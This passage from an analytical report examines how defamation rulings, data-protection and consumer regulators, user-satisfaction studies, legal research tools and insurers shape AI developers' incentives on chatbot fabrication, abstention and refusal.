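- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
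- He could not recover damages. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not made the request for a retraction that punitive damages require.

The ruling's ground on fault matters most for a developer's incentives. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to avoid such errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no witness to contradict him. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, attributes the win on this ground to those efforts and to OpenAI's warnings. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist.

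None of these grounds depends on how often ChatGPT makes false accusations. Suppose one developer's chatbot makes a false accusation in one of every 1,000 answers about people, but the developer constantly warns users about errors and documents its efforts to reduce them. A rival's chatbot does so in one of every 100,000 but carries no warning. The rival could offer its low error rate as evidence of care, but it would lack the defence that readers had reason to doubt the answer. The first developer might well be safer in court, even though its chatbot makes false accusations a hundred times as often.

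Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She was right that negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, but Goldman's blog points out that it is hard to judge OpenAI's care by industry practice, because the company is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

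The effect of disclaimers is more contentious. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters' comparison of OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Volokh has likewise argued that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. Goldman's blog observes that such suits are pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* reads the decision more narrowly, as suggesting that developers may escape liability for isolated errors if they try to reduce them and warn users.

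Walters' case was unusually weak because the only person known to have read the chatbot's accusation did not believe it, and Walters lost nothing as a result. A court might treat a disclaimer differently if an employer had believed a similar accusation and rejected a job applicant over it.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for a Munich publishing house. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. A second version linked it to unexpected bills after phone calls. Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One cited source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

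On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating eight of ten contested claims about a publisher (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is an interim injunction, so it includes no damages, but Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for content on other people's websites only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that this protection did not cover the overview because it was Google's own statement. Google's AI had organised and worded it independently, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and Google could have checked it against those pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a further argument that the publisher would otherwise have no remedy,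 because the websites' owners had never made the false claims. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

German courts can issue this kind of injunction without finding that the defendant was careless, so the evidence of effort that helped OpenAI in Georgia would not have protected Google. A low overall error rate would not have helped either, because the publisher only had to show that these particular statements were false.

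The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that a German court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the overview to a front-page headline, for which a newspaper is liable even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

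The judges also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, although it had a label identifying it as AI-generated and a menu with further information. A prominent warning in the text itself might have let Google win, but the comparison with headlines suggests that the judges would have been sceptical.

The decision was not final in June. The news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* quotes Google's statement that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate and says the company would appeal. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported the challenge on June 15.

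### Starbuck v. Google and Keene v. Google

The two American rulings against Google in 2026 only allowed the lawsuits to continue. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would support a legal claim.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and of shooting a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of them are true. Its spokesperson said the suit mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard that Google had addressed in 2023, but all 22 statements date from 2025.

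On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck sued in Delaware, which requires only that success be conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. For the time being, Adams accepted two supposed admissions by Google's AI. It had told Starbuck that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against Google's political opponents. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its statements. That is a strong objection, since a chatbot can make up user statistics as easily as a criminal record, but Adams left it for later because the parties had not yet gathered evidence.

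For this motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question either. She also postponed the argument about disclaimers because she didn't know what warnings Google had displayed or who had seen them. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Google cannot easily avoid the case by arguing that it merely hosts other people's words. Volokh and Bambauer, discussing Starbuck's suit, explain why Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what users post, does not cover AI-generated content.

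James Keene's suit passed a stricter test in a federal court in Illinois. Keene went to prison on drug charges and became an FBI informant there, a story that Apple TV turned into the series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, and one said it was for murdering three women.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene proceed over three of the four overviews in his complaint, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). All three said he was serving a life sentence. Durkin did not let him proceed over the fourth, which said he "was convicted of drug trafficking", presumably because Keene had pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that Durkin granted two of Google's requests to dismiss, denied two others and allowed Keene to amend his complaint.

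Google relied on Walters, but Durkin found that case entirely different. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had received many signs that its answer was false. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts and may see no reason to check further. Google describes search as a way to connect people with "relevant and reliable information". Durkin's reasoning gives some legal support to Google executives' earlier worry that mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a startup.

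Google says a disclaimer always appears with its overviews, while Keene says none appeared in his lawyer's test searches. He filed his amended complaint on October 14, alleging that Google kept publishing false claims about him until late September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that he will have to prove actual malice. The complaint states a minimum claim of $2.5 million in one place and what appears to be $250 million in another.

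### Why complaints matter

Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publisher all told Google about the false statements before they sued. In an American case, a complaint can help show that the company knew about them. Adams distinguished Walters partly because Starbuck says he sent Google's legal department two letters before the first of the 22 statements. Keene complained three times and says that Google apologised each time. The Munich judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anybody complains, because the publisher had already complained.

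Google handled the publisher's complaint slowly. The publisher's lawyers emailed a warning letter on February 2, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form. A similar overview still appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

A developer worried only about lawsuits would have reason to deal with complaints before reducing errors overall. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people, of whom ten find out and complain. Halving the error rate would spare about 500 people, including about five of the ten who complained. Blocking the ten names would probably cost less, and it would deal with every case in which somebody can prove the company knew, but the other 990 people would still be falsely accused.

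This calculation changes if a plaintiff can win without proving that the developer knew the output was false. In the United States, private individuals and companies that are not public figures may only have to show negligence. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, is suing Google over a search result that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, customers cancelled contracts as a result. Daily Journal puts the claim at $110 million to $210 million. The lower figure is nearly a hundred times the total of recorded sanctions for AI errors in court filings. A federal court returned the case to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline.

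### A settlement, an arbitration and an airline

Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The other terms are not public, and the settlement did not resolve the question of liability. Meta may have been as concerned about a campaign by a well-known activist as about losing in court.

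Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a 2023 suit in which Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sought $25 million from Microsoft because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court granted Microsoft's request to send the dispute to arbitration, which took it out of public view.

The clearest finding of liability with damages was against an airline, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer who asked about bereavement fares that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

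The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. As in Munich, this did not help the defendant, because the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. But the defendant here was the airline that had deployed the chatbot, and the software's supplier was not a party to the case.

| Case | Defendant | Position by mid-October 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia | OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI | None |
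| Publisher, Munich | Google | Provisional finding of liability, which Google is challenging | 80% of court costs, fines for any breach |
| Starbuck, Delaware | Google | Judge allowed the claim to proceed | None so far |
| Keene, Illinois | Google | Judge allowed part of the claim to proceed | None so far |
| Wolf River, Minnesota | Google | Back in state court | None so far |
| Starbuck, Delaware | Meta | Settlement | Undisclosed |
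| Battle | Microsoft | Sent to arbitration | No public award |
| Moffatt, British Columbia | Air Canada, a deployer | Finding of liability | About C$812 |

### Data protection authorities and the duty of accuracy

Regulators paid attention to false output from early on, but most of the penalties they imposed were for other things. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. It covers information about living people, so an invented birthday can violate it, but an invented court case usually can't. The Munich judges held that the GDPR did not apply to the publisher because a company isn't a natural person.

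On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that ChatGPT's information about people was not always accurate and that the lack of age checks exposed children to unsuitable answers. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data.

OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. To restore service, it had to let people have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that it could not yet correct such information and offered to delete it. Losing a national market for a month is a serious sanction for a fast-growing product, though accuracy was only one of several reasons for the sanction.

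In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The violations it listed were the missing legal basis, poor information for users, an unreported data breach and the lack of age checks, and did not include inaccuracy. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. Even if upheld, the fine would have given OpenAI little financial reason to make ChatGPT more truthful.

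The Austrian privacy group noyb has asked data protection authorities to enforce the accuracy duty. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his sons and mixed this with correct details, such as his home town. In noyb's view, a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the law.

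These complaints are only requests for a finding. European authorities can fine a company that breaks the accuracy principle up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €800 million, more than fifty times the Italian fine. Fines on that scale would give developers a much stronger incentive than any of the defamation suits has so far.

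### Consumer protection and claims about accuracy

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a long demand for documents. The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about the risk that its products would make false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people, and how well consumers understood the reliability of the products' answers. The demand also covered a security incident. It required OpenAI to provide information but didn't establish that the company had broken any law.

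In a later chatbot inquiry with a different focus, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they protected children and teenagers who used chatbots as companions. This fits the view that regulators gave priority to harm, although two inquiries are too few to establish a trend. It fits the rival explanation based on severity equally well, since the inquiry followed reports of teenagers who had died by suicide.

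Consumer protection agencies have an easier case when a company exaggerates its product's accuracy. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle FTC charges that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. In 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, who considered the figure probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

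A company can comply with this kind of rule by improving its product or, more cheaply, by promising less. Italy's competition authority took a similar approach to DeepSeek. In 2025 it investigated the Chinese developer for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, and it closed the case after DeepSeek made commitments, mainly to give clearer warnings.

### EU rules on AI models and defective products

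The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to confirming that regulators cared more about harm. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
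- harmful manipulation of people

Fabrication is not one of the four serious risks the code names. An appendix lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model characteristics that developers should consider when they look for other serious risks. A developer following the code must therefore test whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but would have to examine invented citations only if it thought they could cause harm on a very large scale. This is a reasonable way to rank dangers by severity, but it also gives developers a legal reason to keep putting refusal ahead of factual reliability, whatever newspapers or customers think.

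New EU product liability rules could increase AI developers' liability for some false answers. They apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. Both the company that built the product and the developer of a faulty component can be liable, so a court could hold an AI developer responsible for a model that another company put into its app.

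The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or damage to a reputation. A patient harmed by a false drug dose might therefore have a claim, but a lawyer fined for citing an invented case or someone in Keene's position would not.

Even the patient could have difficulty, because under the rules information is not itself a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same conclusion under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will presumably argue that a chatbot's answer is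 like the newspaper's advice, but their opponents can reply that the software that generated the answer is now a product.

Developers cannot avoid this liability through their terms of use. A warning may still matter, because judges consider how a company presented its product when they decide how safe people could expect it to be. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably count for less in an app that claims to calculate drug doses than in a general-purpose chatbot.

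### Declining to speak about named people

The most serious penalties that developers faced over false output were the temporary loss of the Italian market and the threat of fines in Munich. The Italian order also had several other grounds, and Google can avoid the Munich fines by not repeating particular claims about one publisher and its subsidiary. In each case, the company could reduce its risk by saying less about the people or businesses that complained.

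When noyb's first complainant asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth, the company said it could only block information about him, and could not block the date without blocking everything else. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The filter also blocked the name David Mayer, which OpenAI attributed to a mistake by one of its tools.

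A name filter resembles refusal more than abstention, because it blocks an answer whether or not the model knows the facts. It also affects everyone who shares the name, including people who want a chatbot to describe them correctly. Google responded in a similar but broader way when it withdrew Gemma from AI Studio after a senator's complaint.

A filter is a sensible emergency measure when a chatbot keeps calling someone a murderer, but it protects only people who have discovered the problem and know how to complain. The GDPR's accuracy duty could push developers further, since it applies whether or not the person concerned has noticed the error. The Munich reasoning could too, if higher courts uphold it and drop the need for a complaint. The courts and regulators in the actions described here dealt with particular false statements, exaggerated claims or missing warnings, and none penalised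 a developer for a high error rate.

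## What users, business customers and insurers reward

Consumers have mostly rewarded chatbots for answering, whether or not the answers are correct. Business customers say they want accuracy, but many can't measure it before they buy. Insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI, and those exclusions mainly affect companies that use chatbots, not the developers.

### Xing's prediction

In September 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed that benchmarks should stop penalising "I don't know". Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, responded in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), where he argued that users would quickly leave if ChatGPT gave that answer to even 30% of questions. He had seen something similar in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with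 confident displays, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong.

Xing also objected to the cost of the extra computation. A model has to weigh several possible answers to estimate its confidence, and the expense adds up over millions of questions a day. He made an exception for fields such as chip design, where a mistake can cost millions of dollars and the computation is worth paying for. If he is right, products for business will become cautious before products for consumers do.

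The cost objection is easier to dismiss than the prediction about users, because the added cost depends on the method. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested at least doubles the computing bill. But a developer can also train a model to abstain in a single reply, which adds little to the cost of each answer. GPT-5-mini abstained this way on more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

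### How people rate "I don't know"

The closest test of Xing's prediction is the satisfaction experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which American participants each rated 18 answers. Some participants saw a system that always answered, while others saw one that said it was unable to answer two or four of the questions. Abstentions given without an explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, close to the lowest possible rating. The true and fabricated answers together averaged about 1.9 points more than the abstentions.

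When a chatbot abstained only twice, giving a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with an abstention to 1.91, but the same explanations made no significant difference when it abstained four times.

The participants' ratings of the whole system contradict Xing, though. The ratings combined trust, competence, usefulness and intention to use the system again. They did not differ significantly between the groups, even when the system abstained on 22% of questions. Only people with a strong need for definite answers rated the abstaining systems lower, by about 0.4 points. But participants spent about 17 minutes on the task, had no stake in the answers and could not switch to a competitor, so people who need an answer for work may be less tolerant of abstentions.

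Participants also did not think the abstaining systems' remaining answers were more accurate. This is discouraging for a developer, because each "I don't know" hurts it without adding credibility to the answers its model does give. But participants were right that abstaining had not made the remaining answers more reliable, since half of the answers given in every group were false. A system that abstained only where it would have been wrong might earn more trust, but the experiment did not test one.

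### How people respond to hedged answers

A model can also give an answer and admit doubt about it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people, who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made the participants' own answers more accurate. According to the summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the hedges also made participants less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. A developer that measured users' confidence in its product would therefore have recorded a decline, even though the hedges helped users.

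The value of hedging depends on which answers the model hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which answers were correct added hedges only to the wrong ones. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

The researchers then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the flagged errors and by 18 points on correct answers overall. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that these hedges helped. It does suggest that hedging with a poorly calibrated model could reduce users' confidence in correct answers while giving the developer little protection from wrong ones.

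User preferences also affect training through reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training a chatbot with such a reward model teaches it to sound sure, even if the developer doesn't intend that.

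### Users dislike refusal even more

If user satisfaction had set developers' priorities, refusal should have come last. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Replies that declined for lack of ability, context or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won only 8%. (Voters can also declare a tie, so an average reply wins less than half the time.)

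Pasch's middle group is the closest to abstention, although it also includes replies such as "I can't access live data". These votes don't prove that users would always rather hear "I don't know" than a refusal, because the two kinds of reply respond to different prompts. Users were also more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content.

Refusals affect whether users continue a conversation as well as how they vote. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a risky prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this variation in the logs of 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that he could measure precisely, users were significantly less likely to send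 another message after a refusal, with drops ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect.

These figures only cover behaviour within single conversations. Users who stop after a refusal may return the next day, and those who continue may only be rewording the rejected request, which is Kireyev's explanation for the one sizeable positive estimate. Still, the figures suggest that refusals reduced engagement somewhat.

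Refusal also lost the big companies market share. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that these companies' closed models refused more than open ones, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. The big companies accepted this, so they must have expected some other benefit from refusal, such as less bad press, lower legal risk or less harm to other people. Demand therefore can't explain why refusal came first, though it can still help explain why abstention came late.

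The two findings are consistent because chatbots abstain more often than they refuse, a factor already included in the cost model. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1 in 100 requests and abstains on 10 in 100. Pasch's win rates are 28 percentage points lower for refusals than for ordinary replies, and 20 points lower for abstentions. Averaged over all requests, refusals lower the chatbot's win rate by 0.28 points and abstentions lower it by 2 points, about seven times as much.

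AI judges may have widened the gap. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), they rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but there was no such difference for technical refusals. A developer that replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore stop penalising ethical refusals while still penalising abstention.

### A billion users

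ChatGPT grew to more than a billion weekly users while still making things up. It kept growing even after OpenAI released the reasoning model o3. According to Axios, Altman acknowledged that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, calls chatbots "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He says their makers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness.

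ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence that users don't mind fabrication. Most users could not have noticed most errors. They also had no equally capable chatbot that rarely made things up, so staying with ChatGPT doesn't show that they preferred confidence to accuracy. Some presumably learned to use it for drafting emails and avoided it for facts. ChatGPT might also have grown faster if it had been more reliable. Most of its users pay nothing, so the number of users is a poor guide to what paying customers would reward.

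### What business customers say and do

Businesses regularly rank inaccuracy at or near the top of their concerns about AI. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. McKinsey sells advice on managing such risks, and it surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who are more likely than most to call a risk relevant.

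Concern about the accuracy of AI responses seems to have grown as companies moved from trials to daily use. MediaPost's *Data Shows Accuracy And Security Are Major AI-Related Concerns* covers a 2025 survey by Lucidworks, a search software company, of 1,600 executives and other decision-makers. Worry about accuracy had risen eightfold since 2023, although worry about deployment costs had risen eighteenfold.

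Reported losses vary with the wording of the question. CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* says that in McKinsey's general AI survey of 2025, 30% had experienced a negative consequence from inaccuracy, more than from any other cause. Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* reports a survey for GoTo, a seller of IT support software, in which about a quarter of IT leaders said AI mistakes had affected customers, clients or profits. But only about 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's trust survey reported an AI "incident". AI errors seem to be common in business, but far fewer seem serious enough for a company to record as an incident.

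These errors have not stopped companies from buying. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 44% of organisations using AI were expanding it across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. Most expected to increase their investment, though about a fifth said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Nearly two thirds of respondents to the trust survey named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to making full use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but that answer doesn't separate false statements from hacking.

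A company that wants an accurate chatbot has to be able to tell which ones are accurate. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of corporate AI buyers in which a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. They complained that many products had "similar messaging". Suppose one tool gets 5 in 100 answers wrong, another gets 20 wrong, and each error costs the buyer $10. The better tool is worth $150 more per 100 answers. But if both sellers promise accuracy and the buyer can't test either tool, the buyer will pay the same for both, and the better seller can't recover what it spent on reliability. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

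### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Law firms should be among the customers most willing to pay for accuracy, since a judge may fine them for citing an invented case. LexisNexis advertised its legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said that its assistant, CoCounsel, did not make up facts. Both companies combined language models from developers such as OpenAI with legal databases. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million in June 2023, within days of the sanctions order in Mata v. Avianca.

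In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the source of the 17% to 33% hallucination rates already mentioned for legal research tools. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, preregistered their plan, and tested three specialised tools and GPT-4. Some questions contained a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or didn't provide support for its statements. The last column below is calculated from their results.

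| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three specialised tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly by leaving questions unanswered, and when it gave a complete answer it was wrong about as often as GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly better on both counts, and it still hallucinated on about one in six questions.

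The vendors disputed what the test showed. LexisNexis said its promise covered the linked citations, which lead to real documents, and not everything the tool wrote about them. Thomson Reuters said Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests on real customer questions. Both replies have some merit, since the researchers deliberately chose many difficult questions. But a lawyer reading "hallucination-free" would hardly have expected the tool to cite a real case and misstate what it decided.

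In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a later test using about 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT with web search and three specialised tools each got roughly 80% right, while lawyers working without AI got about 70%. The test did not include the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show whether they had improved. The specialised tools scored higher on source quality, but a law firm would have gained almost no accuracy by choosing one over ChatGPT.

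The legal market rewarded the promise of accuracy years before anyone outside the vendors had confirmed it. Much of the reward went to publishers, who owned the databases, rather than to the developers of the underlying models.

OpenAI took some of this business itself. In April 2024 it described a model it had trained on case law for Harvey, a start-up serving large law firms. OpenAI reported an 83% increase in factual responses and said that lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. The figures come from a sales announcement, but they show a developer working specifically on factual reliability for customers who would pay for it. This is the exception Xing made for costly mistakes. Other business customers, such as Jasper's marketing firms, had less reason to pay for reliability.

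### Insurers and indemnities

Insurers can put a price on the risk of AI errors, which would give companies a reason to choose reliable models. So far, many insurers have preferred to exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Depending on the version, these exclusions remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, for harms such as defamation, or for both. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which removes cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

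In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. An exclusion binds only the policyholder whose insurer adds it, usually a deployer. If a law firm's professional policy contained Berkley's wording, the firm would have to pay a client's claim over an invented citation itself. As with court sanctions, the developer would lose nothing directly.

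Other insurers cover the failures that these exclusions leave out. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's measured accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the customer could claim for the resulting losses. The policy gives companies a reason to measure accuracy, because Armilla has to assess a model before insuring it. But it only covers a decline from the starting level, so a chatbot that has always been wrong 15% of the time wouldn't trigger a payment.

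Developers also have trouble buying insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that this was well short of what it might need. Another source said the $300 million figure was far too high. But the lawsuits behind the concern about cover were mainly about copyright and deaths, not ordinary factual errors.

Contracts between developers and business customers follow the same pattern. In autumn 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Neither made a comparable promise about false statements, and OpenAI continued to tell customers in its terms to check the output for accuracy. Customers may have cared more about copyright, but it is at least as likely that developers knew how often their models were wrong and would not insure anyone against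 the errors.

### What developers changed, and when

If court cases had pushed developers towards accuracy, the main changes should have come after the cases. The table lists some of those changes alongside the number of cases in Charlotin's database and OpenAI's own counts of paying business users.

| Date | Change | Court cases listed | OpenAI's business users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | Bing cites web pages, OpenAI announces browsing for ChatGPT and publishes a factuality figure for GPT-4 | Mata's false citations not yet public news | No business edition of ChatGPT |
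| April 2024 | OpenAI describes its case-law model for Harvey | Fewer than 149 | 600,000 |
| October 2024 | ChatGPT search, with links to sources, opens to paying users | Fewer than 149 | 1 million (September) |
| January 2025 | Anthropic offers business developers a feature that cites passages in their documents | Fewer than 149 | More than 1 million |
| August 2025 | OpenAI advertises GPT-5 with figures for factual errors | Between 149 and 690 | 5 million |
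| October 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its policy on legal and medical advice | Between 149 and 690 | More than 5 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's legal add-on for Claude attracts wide attention | Between 690 and 1,455 | More than 5 million |

The earliest changes came too soon for the court cases to have caused them. Microsoft and OpenAI were connecting chatbots to the web in early 2023, at least two months before newspapers reported the invented cases in Mata. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 that March, it claimed that the model was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual responses, and printed the claim beside its figure for disallowed content. Factual accuracy was therefore already a selling point when there was little business market and hardly any court sanctions. Competition with Google is a more plausible reason, since a chatbot needs current information and links to replace a search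 engine.

In 2025, OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as giving about 45% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-4o, and about 80% fewer than o3 when GPT-5 reasoned first. These figures were more specific than those in its earlier advertising, but publishing them was not a new response to the growing number of sanctions.

The new policy of October 2025 looks most like a reaction to legal trouble. It covers advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice and the tailored legal advice at issue in Nippon Life's suit, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. News outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice, but OpenAI denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed.

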